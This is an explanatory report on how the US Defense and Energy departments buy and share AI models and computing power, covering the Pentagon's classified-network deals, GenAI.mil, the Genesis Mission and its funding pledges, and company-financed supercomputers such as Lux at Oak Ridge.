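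The companies had already accepted different terms for unclassified work. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI agreed to "all lawful uses" and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the same clause but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its safeguards in place. A department that buys from several labs can therefore give a task to whichever model will do it. This helps when one model wrongly refuses harmless requests, but it also means that one company's safeguards cannot prevent a use that another company allows.

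### Classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to put companies' AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that the announcement first named seven companies and that Oracle joined later as the eighth. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

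The eight companies are not interchangeable suppliers of frontier models. The table compares them with Anthropic, the only company that won a 2025 award but was not part of the later arrangements. The last column refers to GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work.

| Company | Main business in AI | 2025 prototype award | May 2026 classified agreement | Model on GenAI.mil, August 31, 2026 |
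|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Gemini, cloud services and chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud services | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Chips and AI software | No | Yes | No |
| Reflection | Model development | No | Yes | No |

Only three of the eight companies (OpenAI, Google and SpaceX) also had a 2025 award to develop frontier AI. The cloud companies matter because a model can't be used on a secret network without approved machines to run it. But if ChatGPT runs on Microsoft's machines, OpenAI and Microsoft together provide one service, and a failure at either can stop it.

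These agreements also make it harder to distinguish buying access to a model from holding its weights. Users on a closed network cannot send requests to the company's data center, so machines inside the network must hold a copy of the weights. The department may still have no right to examine that copy, retrain it or give it to another company. Having the copy under guard would make it easier to seize in an emergency, but would not give the department the staff and methods needed to build the next model.

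The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on the classified networks. Those resources could include chips, engineers, money or all of them. The announcement gives no amounts and doesn't show that the companies have reserved any capacity for the government. The department is separately spending as much as $9 billion on data centers and computing customized for its security needs, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

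Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had released almost nothing about the terms. In a July 6 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight agreements by July 20. She asked whether the companies had accepted identical terms and whether the department had made any of them an offer it had denied Anthropic. She also questioned the choice of Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly.

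Two of Warren's questions bear directly on the case for buying from several suppliers. She asked how the department decides which model to use for a task, and what tests it runs to compare the models' accuracy. Good tests could show, for example, that Gemini is best at reading satellite images and ChatGPT at writing code, and the department could assign the work accordingly. Without such tests, competition may reward the company with the most persuasive sales staff or the loosest restrictions.

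Warren also cited a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". Competition gives buyers this kind of leverage, but here the companies are competing over safeguards as well as price and quality. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts, rather than laws and regulations, are increasingly setting the rules for military AI. If she is right, secret contract terms make it hard for Congress to know those rules.

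### GenAI.mil

The most visible result of buying from several labs is GenAI.mil, a secure website that the department launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only frontier model on it at first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three have approval for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

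This history only partly supports the claim that commercial buying is fast. The department opened the portal about five months after the July awards, which is very quick for software on such a scale. But officials said at the launch that the other models would follow soon, and users waited almost nine months for a second one.

According to the War Department, 1.3 million people had used the portal by May 2026, generating "tens of millions of prompts". Even 90 million prompts would be only about 70 per person over five months, or less than one every two days, so the average user was not relying on the portal for daily work.

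One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official connect other software to the models, use them inside an email inbox or build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. But the department had reported in May that users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The official and the department may be using the word differently, since it could refer to anything from a saved set of instructions for filling out travel forms to a much more complex program that can act across several systems.

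One anonymous official's report of a twelvefold difference is weak evidence about the whole department, but it points to a problem that neither more suppliers nor a merger would solve. The official already had access to capable models at work but lacked the permission and software to connect them to everyday tasks such as email, and owning OpenAI would not by itself provide these.

### What the contracts combine

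The agreements do not create a larger training run, since none of their public terms link the companies' chips or call for two labs to train one model together. They also do little for total research compute. The payments might help a lab rent more chips, and military test data might help it choose better experiments, but OpenAI, Google and xAI still plan their research separately and may repeat much of each other's work.

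Under the contracts, each company and the department share models and know-how mainly with each other. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are on one website, where a user can give all three the same problem and compare the answers. OpenAI also agreed in February to place engineers with military units to help them use its system. But none of this lets OpenAI see how Google trained Gemini. The department may learn useful things from each lab's briefings, but it cannot freely pass one company's trade secrets to another, and the labs would tell it less if it could.

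The closest thing to joint work is a group the department planned to convene, with leaders from the frontier labs, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes it as a forum for discussing new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. Such a group could agree on common tests or warn its members about a shared security threat. OpenAI does not describe it as having authority over anyone's chips or research.

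The department can partly coordinate how its own people use the models. It can choose the tasks, set security standards for every supplier, and move work from one company to another. It has no comparable say over what the labs train next, when they release it, or whether they stop for safety work. It can ordinarily influence those decisions by offering or withdrawing business, but few labs would delay a major training run for a customer that had committed $2 million.

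## The Genesis Mission and the case for a shared scientific platform

The Defense Department mostly buys what AI companies already make. The Energy Department has more to trade, because its 17 national laboratories run supercomputers, scientific instruments and datasets that no AI company has. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, tries to connect these with one another and with the companies' models. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the goal is to double what the country gets from its spending on science and engineering within ten years. That would take growth of about 7% a year, though scientists have no agreed unit for measuring this productivity.

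### What the laboratories could add

Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. In the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026), he argues that AI, supercomputers, quantum computers, scientific instruments and automation can speed up research far more together than separately. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil calls his vision an "Internet of Science".

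Suppose a laboratory wants a metal that lasts longer inside a fusion reactor. An AI model proposes a thousand alloys, a supercomputer simulates how each would behave, and a robotic workshop makes and tests the best twenty. The model then uses the measurements to propose a thousand better alloys. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, described such cycles as "closed, self-reinforcing loops" in GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). A frontier AI lab could propose the alloys alone, but it would struggle with the rest because it has no irradiated steel and no records of how earlier alloys failed.

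Some government data would be hard for a company to get at any price. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists a project in which the Department of Veterans Affairs will use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on its health records and genetic data, with the aim of detecting disease earlier. In another, NASA and the Energy Department will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

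This argument differs from the one for merging AI companies. If Ash takes over Birch, it gets more chips and engineers of the kind it already had. When a laboratory works with Ash, each side gets something it lacks, and both can stay independent, with Ash keeping its weights and the laboratory keeping its records.

However, the gains depend on the slowest step in the loop. If choosing an alloy takes ten days and testing it takes ninety, using a model to choose instantly shortens the cycle by only a tenth. If robots also cut the testing to thirty days, the whole cycle runs more than three times as fast. That is why the Energy Department is paying for automated laboratories as well as models. Its December 2025 awards included 14 projects in robotics and automation, and in October 2026 it announced another $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds.

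Preparing old data is another slow step. Gil acknowledged in Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) that making existing datasets ready for AI still requires "a huge amount of effort". For example, old furnace temperatures are of little use to a model if nobody recorded which alloy was in the furnace.

### The order and the platform

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems with AI agents, simulation software, models for particular sciences, public and proprietary datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. The Energy Department is also adding company-financed supercomputers, such as Solstice, Equinox, Lux and Discovery,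 to its laboratories.

The American Science Cloud stores the platform's models and data and distributes them to researchers. It is more like a shared library that can send work to existing machines than a new data center. A chemist could find a dataset there, choose a model trained on similar data, and run the two together on a laboratory's supercomputer. A separate group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, builds scientific models from the department's data. Spears told GovCIO Media that without the Cloud, researchers would be building separate AI systems.

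The order asked the secretary to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one national problem within 270 days, or by August 21, 2026. The department unveiled the platform in July, about a month early. By then the mission had spread beyond the Energy Department to more than 15 agencies, and its list of national science and technology challenges had grown from 26 to 33.

The order lets the energy secretary set priorities for the department's resources and requires the secretary to bring those used for the mission onto one platform. The president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies and tries to keep them from duplicating each other's work. Neither official gains power over private companies' chips under the order. Companies join by agreement, and the secretary must prepare standard terms for sharing data and models, protecting trade secrets, and deciding who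 owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

### Who gets access

A research team gains access to the platform mainly by winning an award. The Department of Energy calls for proposals, reviewers judge the proposals' scientific merit, and the chosen teams negotiate terms. The department can still withdraw during negotiations. Successful teams can use software for building AI agents, models supplied by industry partners, and supercomputers at the laboratories and partner facilities, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Users from outside the government must also pass security vetting and follow export-control and privacy rules.

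The first big call for proposals drew the largest response in the department's history. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reported more than 5,000 proposals in the first year, fewer than 6% of which became projects. Large teams had to include a private partner, while small teams were only encouraged to have one, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

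After a team wins an award, someone still has to decide how many hours it gets and on which machine. The department has long used a program called INCITE to distribute up to 60% of the time on its largest open supercomputers to several dozen peer-reviewed projects. Donated time on a company's cloud is harder to allocate fairly, because the company may limit which services its credits cover. A biologist with an excellent proposal might have to rewrite her software before she can use credits for a cloud it wasn't built for.

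### From $320 million in awards to $2.4 billion in pledges

Announcements about Genesis often give a dollar figure, but the figures measure different things.

| Date | Announcement | Who is giving | What kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | More than $320 million | Energy Department | Federal research awards |
| December 18, 2025 | 24 memorandums | Companies and other organizations | Non-binding statements of intent |
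| February 9, 2026 | Genesis Mission Consortium | Its members | A forum for finding and organizing partnerships |
| July 22, 2026 | More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding calls, data and facilities |
| July 22, 2026 | More than $800 million | Consortium members | Credits, model access, expertise and some cash |
| October 8, 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 industry partners | AI tools and compute credits |

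The $320 million paid for the Science Cloud, the models consortium, the robotics projects and 37 awards for preparing data and refining models. It is the most straightforward item in the table because the government spent its own money on specified work.

The memorandums came eight days later, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and AMD each signed one. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories had either expressed interest in the mission or already had relevant projects with the department. Particle News' *White House DOE Secure MOUs With 24 Tech Firms for Genesis Mission* described the documents as a basis for later agreements rather than contracts for services. The memorandums still require anything produced for Genesis to be "architecture-agnostic",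 which matters for pooling because it should let a program written for Nvidia's chips run on AMD's as well.

The consortium gave these partners a place to meet. The University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026) described the consortium's job as identifying valuable partnerships among its members and others. By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear security sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Gil told Wilkinson in November that about 70 organizations were taking part. Some reports confuse the consortium's members with the much larger group of 342 institutions that share in the July research awards.

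The White House described the $5 billion as federal commitments that include research awards and access to existing datasets and research facilities, so it is not a budget for Genesis. Opening a National Institutes of Health cancer database to the mission, for example, can help researchers a great deal without adding new money to the program.

In October, Nvidia made the largest pledge, at $1 billion, followed by AMD at $500 million and OpenAI at $200 million. Google and Anthropic each pledged $150 million, even though the Defense Department had barred Anthropic's products. These figures come from IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026). The five pledges total $2 billion, which leaves $400 million for the other six companies, including Amazon Web Services and the memory chip maker Micron. Nvidia's pledge is spread over five years, an average of $200 million a year, according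 to Constantin's *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (2026).

The $2.4 billion probably includes most of the $800 million announced in July. Adding the two gives $3.2 billion, but Wilkinson reported in late November that industry partners had committed $2.5 billion to the whole initiative. If so, at most about $100 million of the companies' July pledges is missing from the October total. The overlap may be incomplete because the July figure also covered nonprofits and philanthropies, whose gifts would not appear in an industry total. Outsiders can't calculate the exact overlap without a list of the July pledges, but $3.2 billion is almost certainly too high for the companies.

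### Why credits are not cash or chips

Microsoft explained what its $60 million pledge would include. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called the pledge "a mere drop in the bucket" and reported that $40 million of it would be credits for Microsoft's cloud and AI services, available over three years. The other $20 million would pay for engineering and support to help researchers use them. At $2 per chip-hour, the credits would buy 20 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 760 chips running for the whole three years.

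A laboratory with $40 million in cash could rent those chips from the cheapest supplier, buy a microscope, or hire technicians to clean up old data. With credits, it can only use Microsoft's services at Microsoft's prices. If it had bought chips instead, it would still own them after the three years, but it would also have had to pay for the building and the electricity.

Credits also cost the donor less than their face value. Suppose OpenAI spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar of model use it sells. Its $200 million pledge would then cost at most $80 million, and any credits that expired unused would cost almost nothing. The company also gets publicity and useful feedback from scientists, some of whom will become paying customers once their credits run out. Still, $50,000 in credits saves a researcher the full $50,000 if they were about to buy that much of OpenAI's services anyway.

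Credits for a model can also be used for less than credits for machines. With OpenAI's credits, a team could ask the company's models to read papers or suggest drug candidates, but it might not be able to run its own program for simulating how a molecule fits into a protein. These simulations would make up most of the drug search that Ash, Birch and Cedar are supposed to do.

Above all, a credit does not guarantee that a chip will be available when the holder needs it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), or Phoenix, pointed out that the large cloud companies were already short of computing power, and that it was unclear how they would set any aside for scientists. A company can honor a $10 million credit and still make its holder wait behind customers who reserved machines.

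### The first 297 projects

The department says the platform's first-year portfolio has 297 projects. It announced 278 in July and 18 more in October, for a total of 296, and has not explained the difference. Universities lead 168 of the July projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. More companies are partners than leaders, with 157 taking part.

Most of the projects are small. The department's call offered $293 million, so if it paid for all 278 July projects, they would average about $1 million each. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 million would rent 57 chips for a year, but most teams also have salaries to pay. The largest July project, which aims to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply, gets $60 million over three years.

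The October awards were more concentrated, with twelve "Phase II" projects sharing $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, a detailed computer simulation, of its experimental fusion machine. A team led by the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold. The project closest to pooling is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which will develop a system that several laboratories can use to design and run their particle accelerators.

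Few results are available to judge yet. At Savannah River National Laboratory, researchers are using AI to study the gases released when nuclear waste is turned into glass. The laboratory's director, Johney Green, told reporters that understanding the gases could let the process run longer with less downtime, but he was describing a hope. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said AI had begun to generate new ideas for designing fusion power plants. Gil has said that the Phase II teams "have already demonstrated what is possible", but gave no measurements of how much faster they work.

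It would be unfair to expect much more from projects that won their awards in July. A better test is the order's requirement that the energy secretary report to the president every year on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes. The first report was due on November 24, 2026. For the alloy search described earlier, a convincing result would be a metal that passed its tests, along with an estimate of how long the old method would have taken to find it.

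### "Super Intelligence (SI) for science"

In October the department began writing "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The change could easily mislead readers of forecasts such as *AI 2027*, because the department uses the phrase for much more ordinary things.

Its robotics announcements show this most clearly. In December 2025 the department was funding "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine, and in October 2026 it was funding "embodied SI" for similar laboratory robots. The RNA database is meant to help train "SI models" for engineering crops and microbes. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026) invites universities to create doctoral programs with "dual competency in SI and another scientific discipline", so the term must refer to a subject that students can learn in four years.

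The new name is therefore not evidence that the government has a superintelligent system or a secret project to build one, but it makes the mission sound closer to full consolidation than it is. When a news report describes Genesis as using superintelligence to speed up discovery, the system involved is usually a specialized model or a commercial chatbot helping with a research task.

### Frontier models at the laboratories

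The laboratories were trying out frontier models well before Genesis began. In February 2025, about a thousand scientists at nine laboratories spent a day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. In most work of this kind, the laboratories buy or borrow access to a model, and the company keeps the weights. The companies expanded this access when they joined Genesis, and Google DeepMind offered the laboratories its specialized tools for science.

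OpenAI went further at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Under an agreement announced in January 2025, it put the weights of one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer with about 2,500 Nvidia processors for AI work. Venado serves Los Alamos and the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Because the model runs on a government machine, their scientists can use it with secret data, such as the results of past weapons tests, that they could not send to a commercial data center.

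This arrangement is a form of pooling, since OpenAI supplied the model, the government supplied the chips and data, and neither had to buy what the other had. It also shows that a frontier lab will put a copy of its model weights, its most valuable file, on a machine it doesn't own if it trusts the security there.

The arrangement has limits that a merger would not have. A copy on a closed machine becomes outdated unless OpenAI keeps delivering new ones, and a model from early 2025 is now far behind the best. Los Alamos also lacks the training methods, so it could not use Venado to build OpenAI's next model. Anthropic and Google learn nothing from OpenAI's weights being there.

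### The COVID-19 consortium of 2020

The government had pooled computing power across companies once before. In March 2020 the White House, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week. Gil, then IBM's director of research, was one of its leaders. Genesis follows the same basic idea on a larger scale.

The consortium grew to 43 members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, several national laboratories, NASA, universities, and supercomputing centers in other countries. Its combined capacity rose from about 330 petaflops to about 600, where one petaflops is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Supercomputer ratings are based on much more precise arithmetic than AI models need, so they aren't directly comparable to the rating of about 1 petaflops for the H100 chips described earlier. At the higher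 precision, an H100 performs at roughly 0.07 petaflops, so the consortium had the equivalent of about 9,000 of them.

Researchers anywhere could send a short proposal to a single website. A panel of scientists judged whether the work was sound and likely to help soon, and a second group looked for a suitable machine among those members had offered. The researchers then dealt directly with the machine's owner. A team testing a million molecules against one of the virus's proteins might go to a national laboratory, while a team with a smaller job and unusual software might get time on a commercial cloud.

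More than 100 projects received computing time this way. They screened existing drugs, modeled the virus's proteins and simulated how droplets spread through a room. The patients they helped are much harder to count, because drug candidates found by computer screening still have to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials. The vaccines that did most to end the emergency did not come from the consortium.

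The consortium organized donated machines very well, though. Competitors joined within days, without a merger or an emergency order, and scientists got access faster than a normal grant would have allowed. This was easier than it would be for Genesis because everyone agreed on the purpose and nobody had to share a commercial secret to help. Members also lent time on separate machines for separate projects, so the consortium never had to make Amazon's chips and a national laboratory's chips work together on one calculation.

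Donations are also a less reliable source of computing power for a long program. In 2020 a company could lend machines knowing that the emergency would pass, but Genesis is supposed to last a decade, and its partners have customers who would pay for the same chips.

### Where the research money comes from

Some critics say the Energy Department is paying for Genesis by taking money from other research. Gil denied this in his November interview with Zhang. He has also spent months asking Congress for more money, and told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

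The criticism is plausible because the order provided no money. The order makes the mission's main activities depend on what Congress provides, and the first $320 million came partly from a 2025 tax law and partly from the department's other appropriations. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November, the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on December 11.

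Gil and his critics may also mean different things by diverting money. Suppose the department's fusion program has $100 million for university research and decides that $30 million of it must go to projects that use AI. Gil could fairly deny that Genesis diverted money from fusion, since the full $100 million still goes to fusion research. But a physicist whose experiment doesn't need AI can now compete for only $70 million, and she could reasonably say that the other $30 million was diverted to Genesis.

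The best way to settle the matter would be to compare the department's ordinary research grants before and after Genesis began, field by field. If those grants shrink while the Genesis awards grow, the critics are largely right, though the change might still be worth making if AI projects produce more discoveries per dollar. In either case, the companies' cloud computing credits can't replace lost grants, because they can't pay graduate students' living expenses.

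### Turning many small projects into one large one

In an emergency, the government might want to use the whole platform for one problem. Some of what it would need is already in place. Researchers have passed security checks, the laboratories have agreed on ways to share data, and software that runs on different makers' chips can move to whichever machine is free. In 2020, the consortium had to organize most of this from scratch.

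The energy secretary could also redirect the government's own machines, because the order lets the secretary set the mission's priorities. Genesis teams working on crops or fusion would then have to wait. The companies would have a say only where they share a machine or supply the model.

Their donated capacity would be much harder to concentrate. Microsoft's $40 million in credits would pay for about 28% of the drug search, which needs 3 million chip-days. If the credits were spent evenly, delivering that share would take three years. To deliver it in ten days, Microsoft would have to free more than 80,000 chips at once, and its public description of the pledge doesn't oblige it to do that. The government would need the company's consent, a contract that reserves capacity, or a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

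Genesis is reasonably well suited to the drug search, because each machine can test its own list of molecules and send back the few that look promising. It is much less suited to training one very large model, because a shared catalog of data and models does not speed up the connection between a laboratory in Tennessee and a company's data center in Iowa.

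## Company-financed supercomputers at national laboratories

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced an arrangement in which companies help pay for a supercomputer at a national laboratory and get part of its computing time. The laboratory supplies the site and electricity, and its staff may also run the machine. This is a closer form of sharing than compute credits, which leave the machines in the companies' own data centers. The first of these shared supercomputers, Lux, opened in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A much larger one, Solstice, is planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

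### Ordinary procurement

When the department buys a supercomputer, a laboratory normally works out what its scientists need, manufacturers bid, and the laboratory picks a bid, often years before delivery because the chips are still being designed. The manufacturer installs the machine and the laboratory tests it. The government pays the full cost, owns the machine, and decides who uses it through programs such as INCITE, and the manufacturer gets no machine time.

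Discovery, another Oak Ridge machine, falls under the "traditional procurement model" and came out of a competitive process, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). The department announced it together with Lux, and news reports often treat the two as a pair. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build Discovery around a future generation of AMD chips. The machine is due to arrive in 2028 and open to users in 2029, according to Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL*.

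HPE will build Mission and Vision, two machines planned for Los Alamos, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the expected years of full deployment. The laboratory's engineers are helping to design the machines, and Nvidia was to send a first server for testing in the summer of 2026. The announcement calls this a partnership but mentions no company investment and no machine time for HPE or Nvidia. The department uses "partnership" for very different deals, so the word alone does not show who pays for a machine or who can use it.

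### How Oak Ridge and AMD share Lux

Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips in just over 500 servers, each with eight chips. AMD and the Department of Energy are both investing in it, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the laboratory's largest computers. OLCF operates Lux for the department, as it did with earlier machines, so AMD depends on the laboratory's staff to keep Lux running and to give AMD's engineers access.

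The two sides divide Lux's computing time rather than its chips. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, about what 400 nodes would supply running continuously. Half, equivalent to 200 nodes (1,600 chips) in constant use, goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half goes to paying users, including AMD, which will use some of it to develop and test its products. AMD will also offer some to other companies and public bodies, and help them run their programs well on its chips.

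These users can keep their results private. Suppose a drug company wants to train a model on its secret data about failed drugs. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, which would give the company 400 nodes for 18 days or about 40 nodes for all six months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.8 million, although the laboratory charges its own rate. Five purchases of this size would fill the paid half and leave nothing for AMD. Projects can last up to five years, so the laboratory could commit much of the paid time well in advance.

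Dividing the machine's time instead of its chips lets a paying user use its hours for jobs of any size, up to nearly the whole machine, and Genesis teams can presumably do the same. A fusion team with a modest allocation could run a job on thousands of chips for a weekend, which it could not do if the laboratory had bought a machine half the size.

Lux's location also helps, because Lux can access the storage system used by Frontier, Oak Ridge's current flagship supercomputer. A team can simulate a thousand reactor designs on Frontier, then use Lux to train an AI model on the results without first copying a huge dataset to a company's cloud.

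Security rules still exclude some work. Lux can handle export-controlled data, but in November 2026 OLCF was still planning the extra protections needed for identifiable health records and data covered by the stricter arms-export rules. Projects like the one to train models on veterans' health records would have to wait for those protections, remove the identifying details or use another machine.

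### What AMD and the department have not explained

The term "public-private partnership" does not specify Lux's legal form. The department could have bought the machine with a contribution from AMD, leased part of it, or accepted it under a research agreement. OLCF does not say who owns the hardware. It says it runs Lux on the department's behalf, which is consistent with either government ownership or partial ownership by AMD. Ownership would matter if AMD wanted to leave the deal or if the department wanted to move the chips elsewhere.

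It is also unclear how much of the money is private. AMD describes Lux and Discovery together as a $1 billion investment of private and public funds, and *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) calls them part of a single $1 billion deal. Neither source divides the sum between the two machines or between AMD and the taxpayer. If each chip in Lux cost $50,000, including its share of the servers and network, Lux would cost about $200 million, and the other $800 million would be for Discovery, which the government is buying in the ordinary way. The $1 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much private money the new model has attracted.

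AMD apparently invests in the machine and also pays for time on it. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy time at a price that covers the laboratory's costs, which fits OLCF's description of the paid half. At $2 per chip-hour, selling all of that half would bring in $28 million a year, but a price based only on costs could be much lower.

Oracle no longer seems to be part of Lux. OLCF originally announced in *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems* that Lux would use Oracle's cloud. Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026, and when the machine opened, OLCF credited only AMD and HPE with building it. None of these organizations has explained the change.

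### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

The Argonne deal, announced a day after Lux, is much larger and harder to assess. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to work with the laboratory on two supercomputers, Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". It does not specify how computing time is divided, who owns the machines, or whether the companies can sell time to others.

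In notes on Solstice, Lockwood writes that it is unclear who is paying for the machine, where it will be located and exactly what research it is for. Verdict reported that both machines would be on Argonne's campus and that companies would contribute "use cases" to Solstice, meaning problems for it to work on. This suggests companies will have some say in the research as well as a share of the machine's time, but Verdict did not report how much.

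Lockwood thinks that Equinox will be an Oracle "dedicated region", a piece of Oracle's cloud installed inside a customer's building. Oracle normally owns and runs the equipment in a dedicated region, so if he is right, Argonne could be more a landlord and main customer than an operator. In a dispute over whose job runs first, Argonne's staff might have to ask Oracle to change the schedule, whereas Oak Ridge's staff could change it themselves on Lux.

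Under the deal, Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to Nvidia chips it already had, though the announcement did not include the number. Scientists could begin adapting their programs while they waited for Equinox.

The table compares the six machines. Where a term is missing, the companies and the department may well have agreed on it privately.

| Machine | AI chips | How the government gets it | Announced division of time | Original date | Status in late 2026 |
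|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | More than 4,000 from AMD | Joint investment with AMD | Half for Genesis, half for paying users | Early 2026 | Open in November |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 from Nvidia | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | None | First half of 2026 | Apparently not open by November |
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 from Nvidia | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | None | None | Planned |
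| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD chips, number not given | Ordinary purchase | No company share | 2028 | Planned |
| Mission and Vision (Los Alamos) | Nvidia chips, number not given | HPE builds them; payment terms not given | No company share | 2027 and 2028 | Planned |

### Promised and actual dates

The department promised Lux for early 2026, but in July AMD described it as still under construction and expected the first funded projects to start in October. On November 16 Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place with a score of about 221 petaflops. Four days later Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live, and by November 24 OLCF was telling users on its website that they could work on it.

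It isn't clear when the first scientists ran their programs. Laboratories often let a few teams try a new machine before it opens, so some of the October projects may have started on time. The ranking proves only that by mid-November the machine could finish a demanding test. If "early 2026" meant the end of March, Lux opened more than seven months late.

Equinox has probably missed its date too. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that construction would begin immediately, with delivery scheduled for the first half of 2026. But Amir's report in November called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which would be wrong if Equinox had opened on schedule. Chips may already be in place at Argonne, since a machine can take months after delivery to enter regular use.

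Solstice has never had a public delivery date, so it cannot be judged late. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted the missing date when the department announced the machine. Solstice would have ten times as many chips as Equinox and about 25 times as many as Lux, so most of the computing power promised under the new model has no public delivery date.

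### Speed and private money

The department's main argument is that investing jointly with companies can cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months. Lux supports this claim fairly well despite its delay. It opened about 13 months after its announcement, while Discovery's users will wait at least three years from the same date.

However, the comparison exaggerates the partnership's effect. AMD was already selling Lux's chips when the department announced the system, and HPE put them in one of its standard servers. Discovery needs chips that were still in development, and the department wants it to be far faster than Frontier. Lux is much slower than Frontier at the precise arithmetic used in scientific simulations. A laboratory with enough cash could have ordered 4,000 existing chips through an ordinary purchase, and might have received them just as quickly.

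Getting the money may be the harder part. The Department of Energy has to ask Congress for funding and often waits a long time for it, while AMD's managers can approve an investment themselves. A partnership lets a laboratory start a project with only part of the money it needs. AMD gets a building with power and cooling, experienced operators, and a prominent place to demonstrate its chips.

Sharing the cost of a supercomputer does not necessarily make its computing time cheaper for the government. Suppose Lux cost $200 million and each side paid half. The government would get half the hours for half the price, the same cost per hour as buying a machine half the size. Its cost per hour would fall if AMD paid more than half or if fees from paying users exceeded the cost of serving them, and would rise if taxpayers put up $150 million for the same half of the hours. The actual shares are not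 public, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest to the real deal.

### Competition and company priorities

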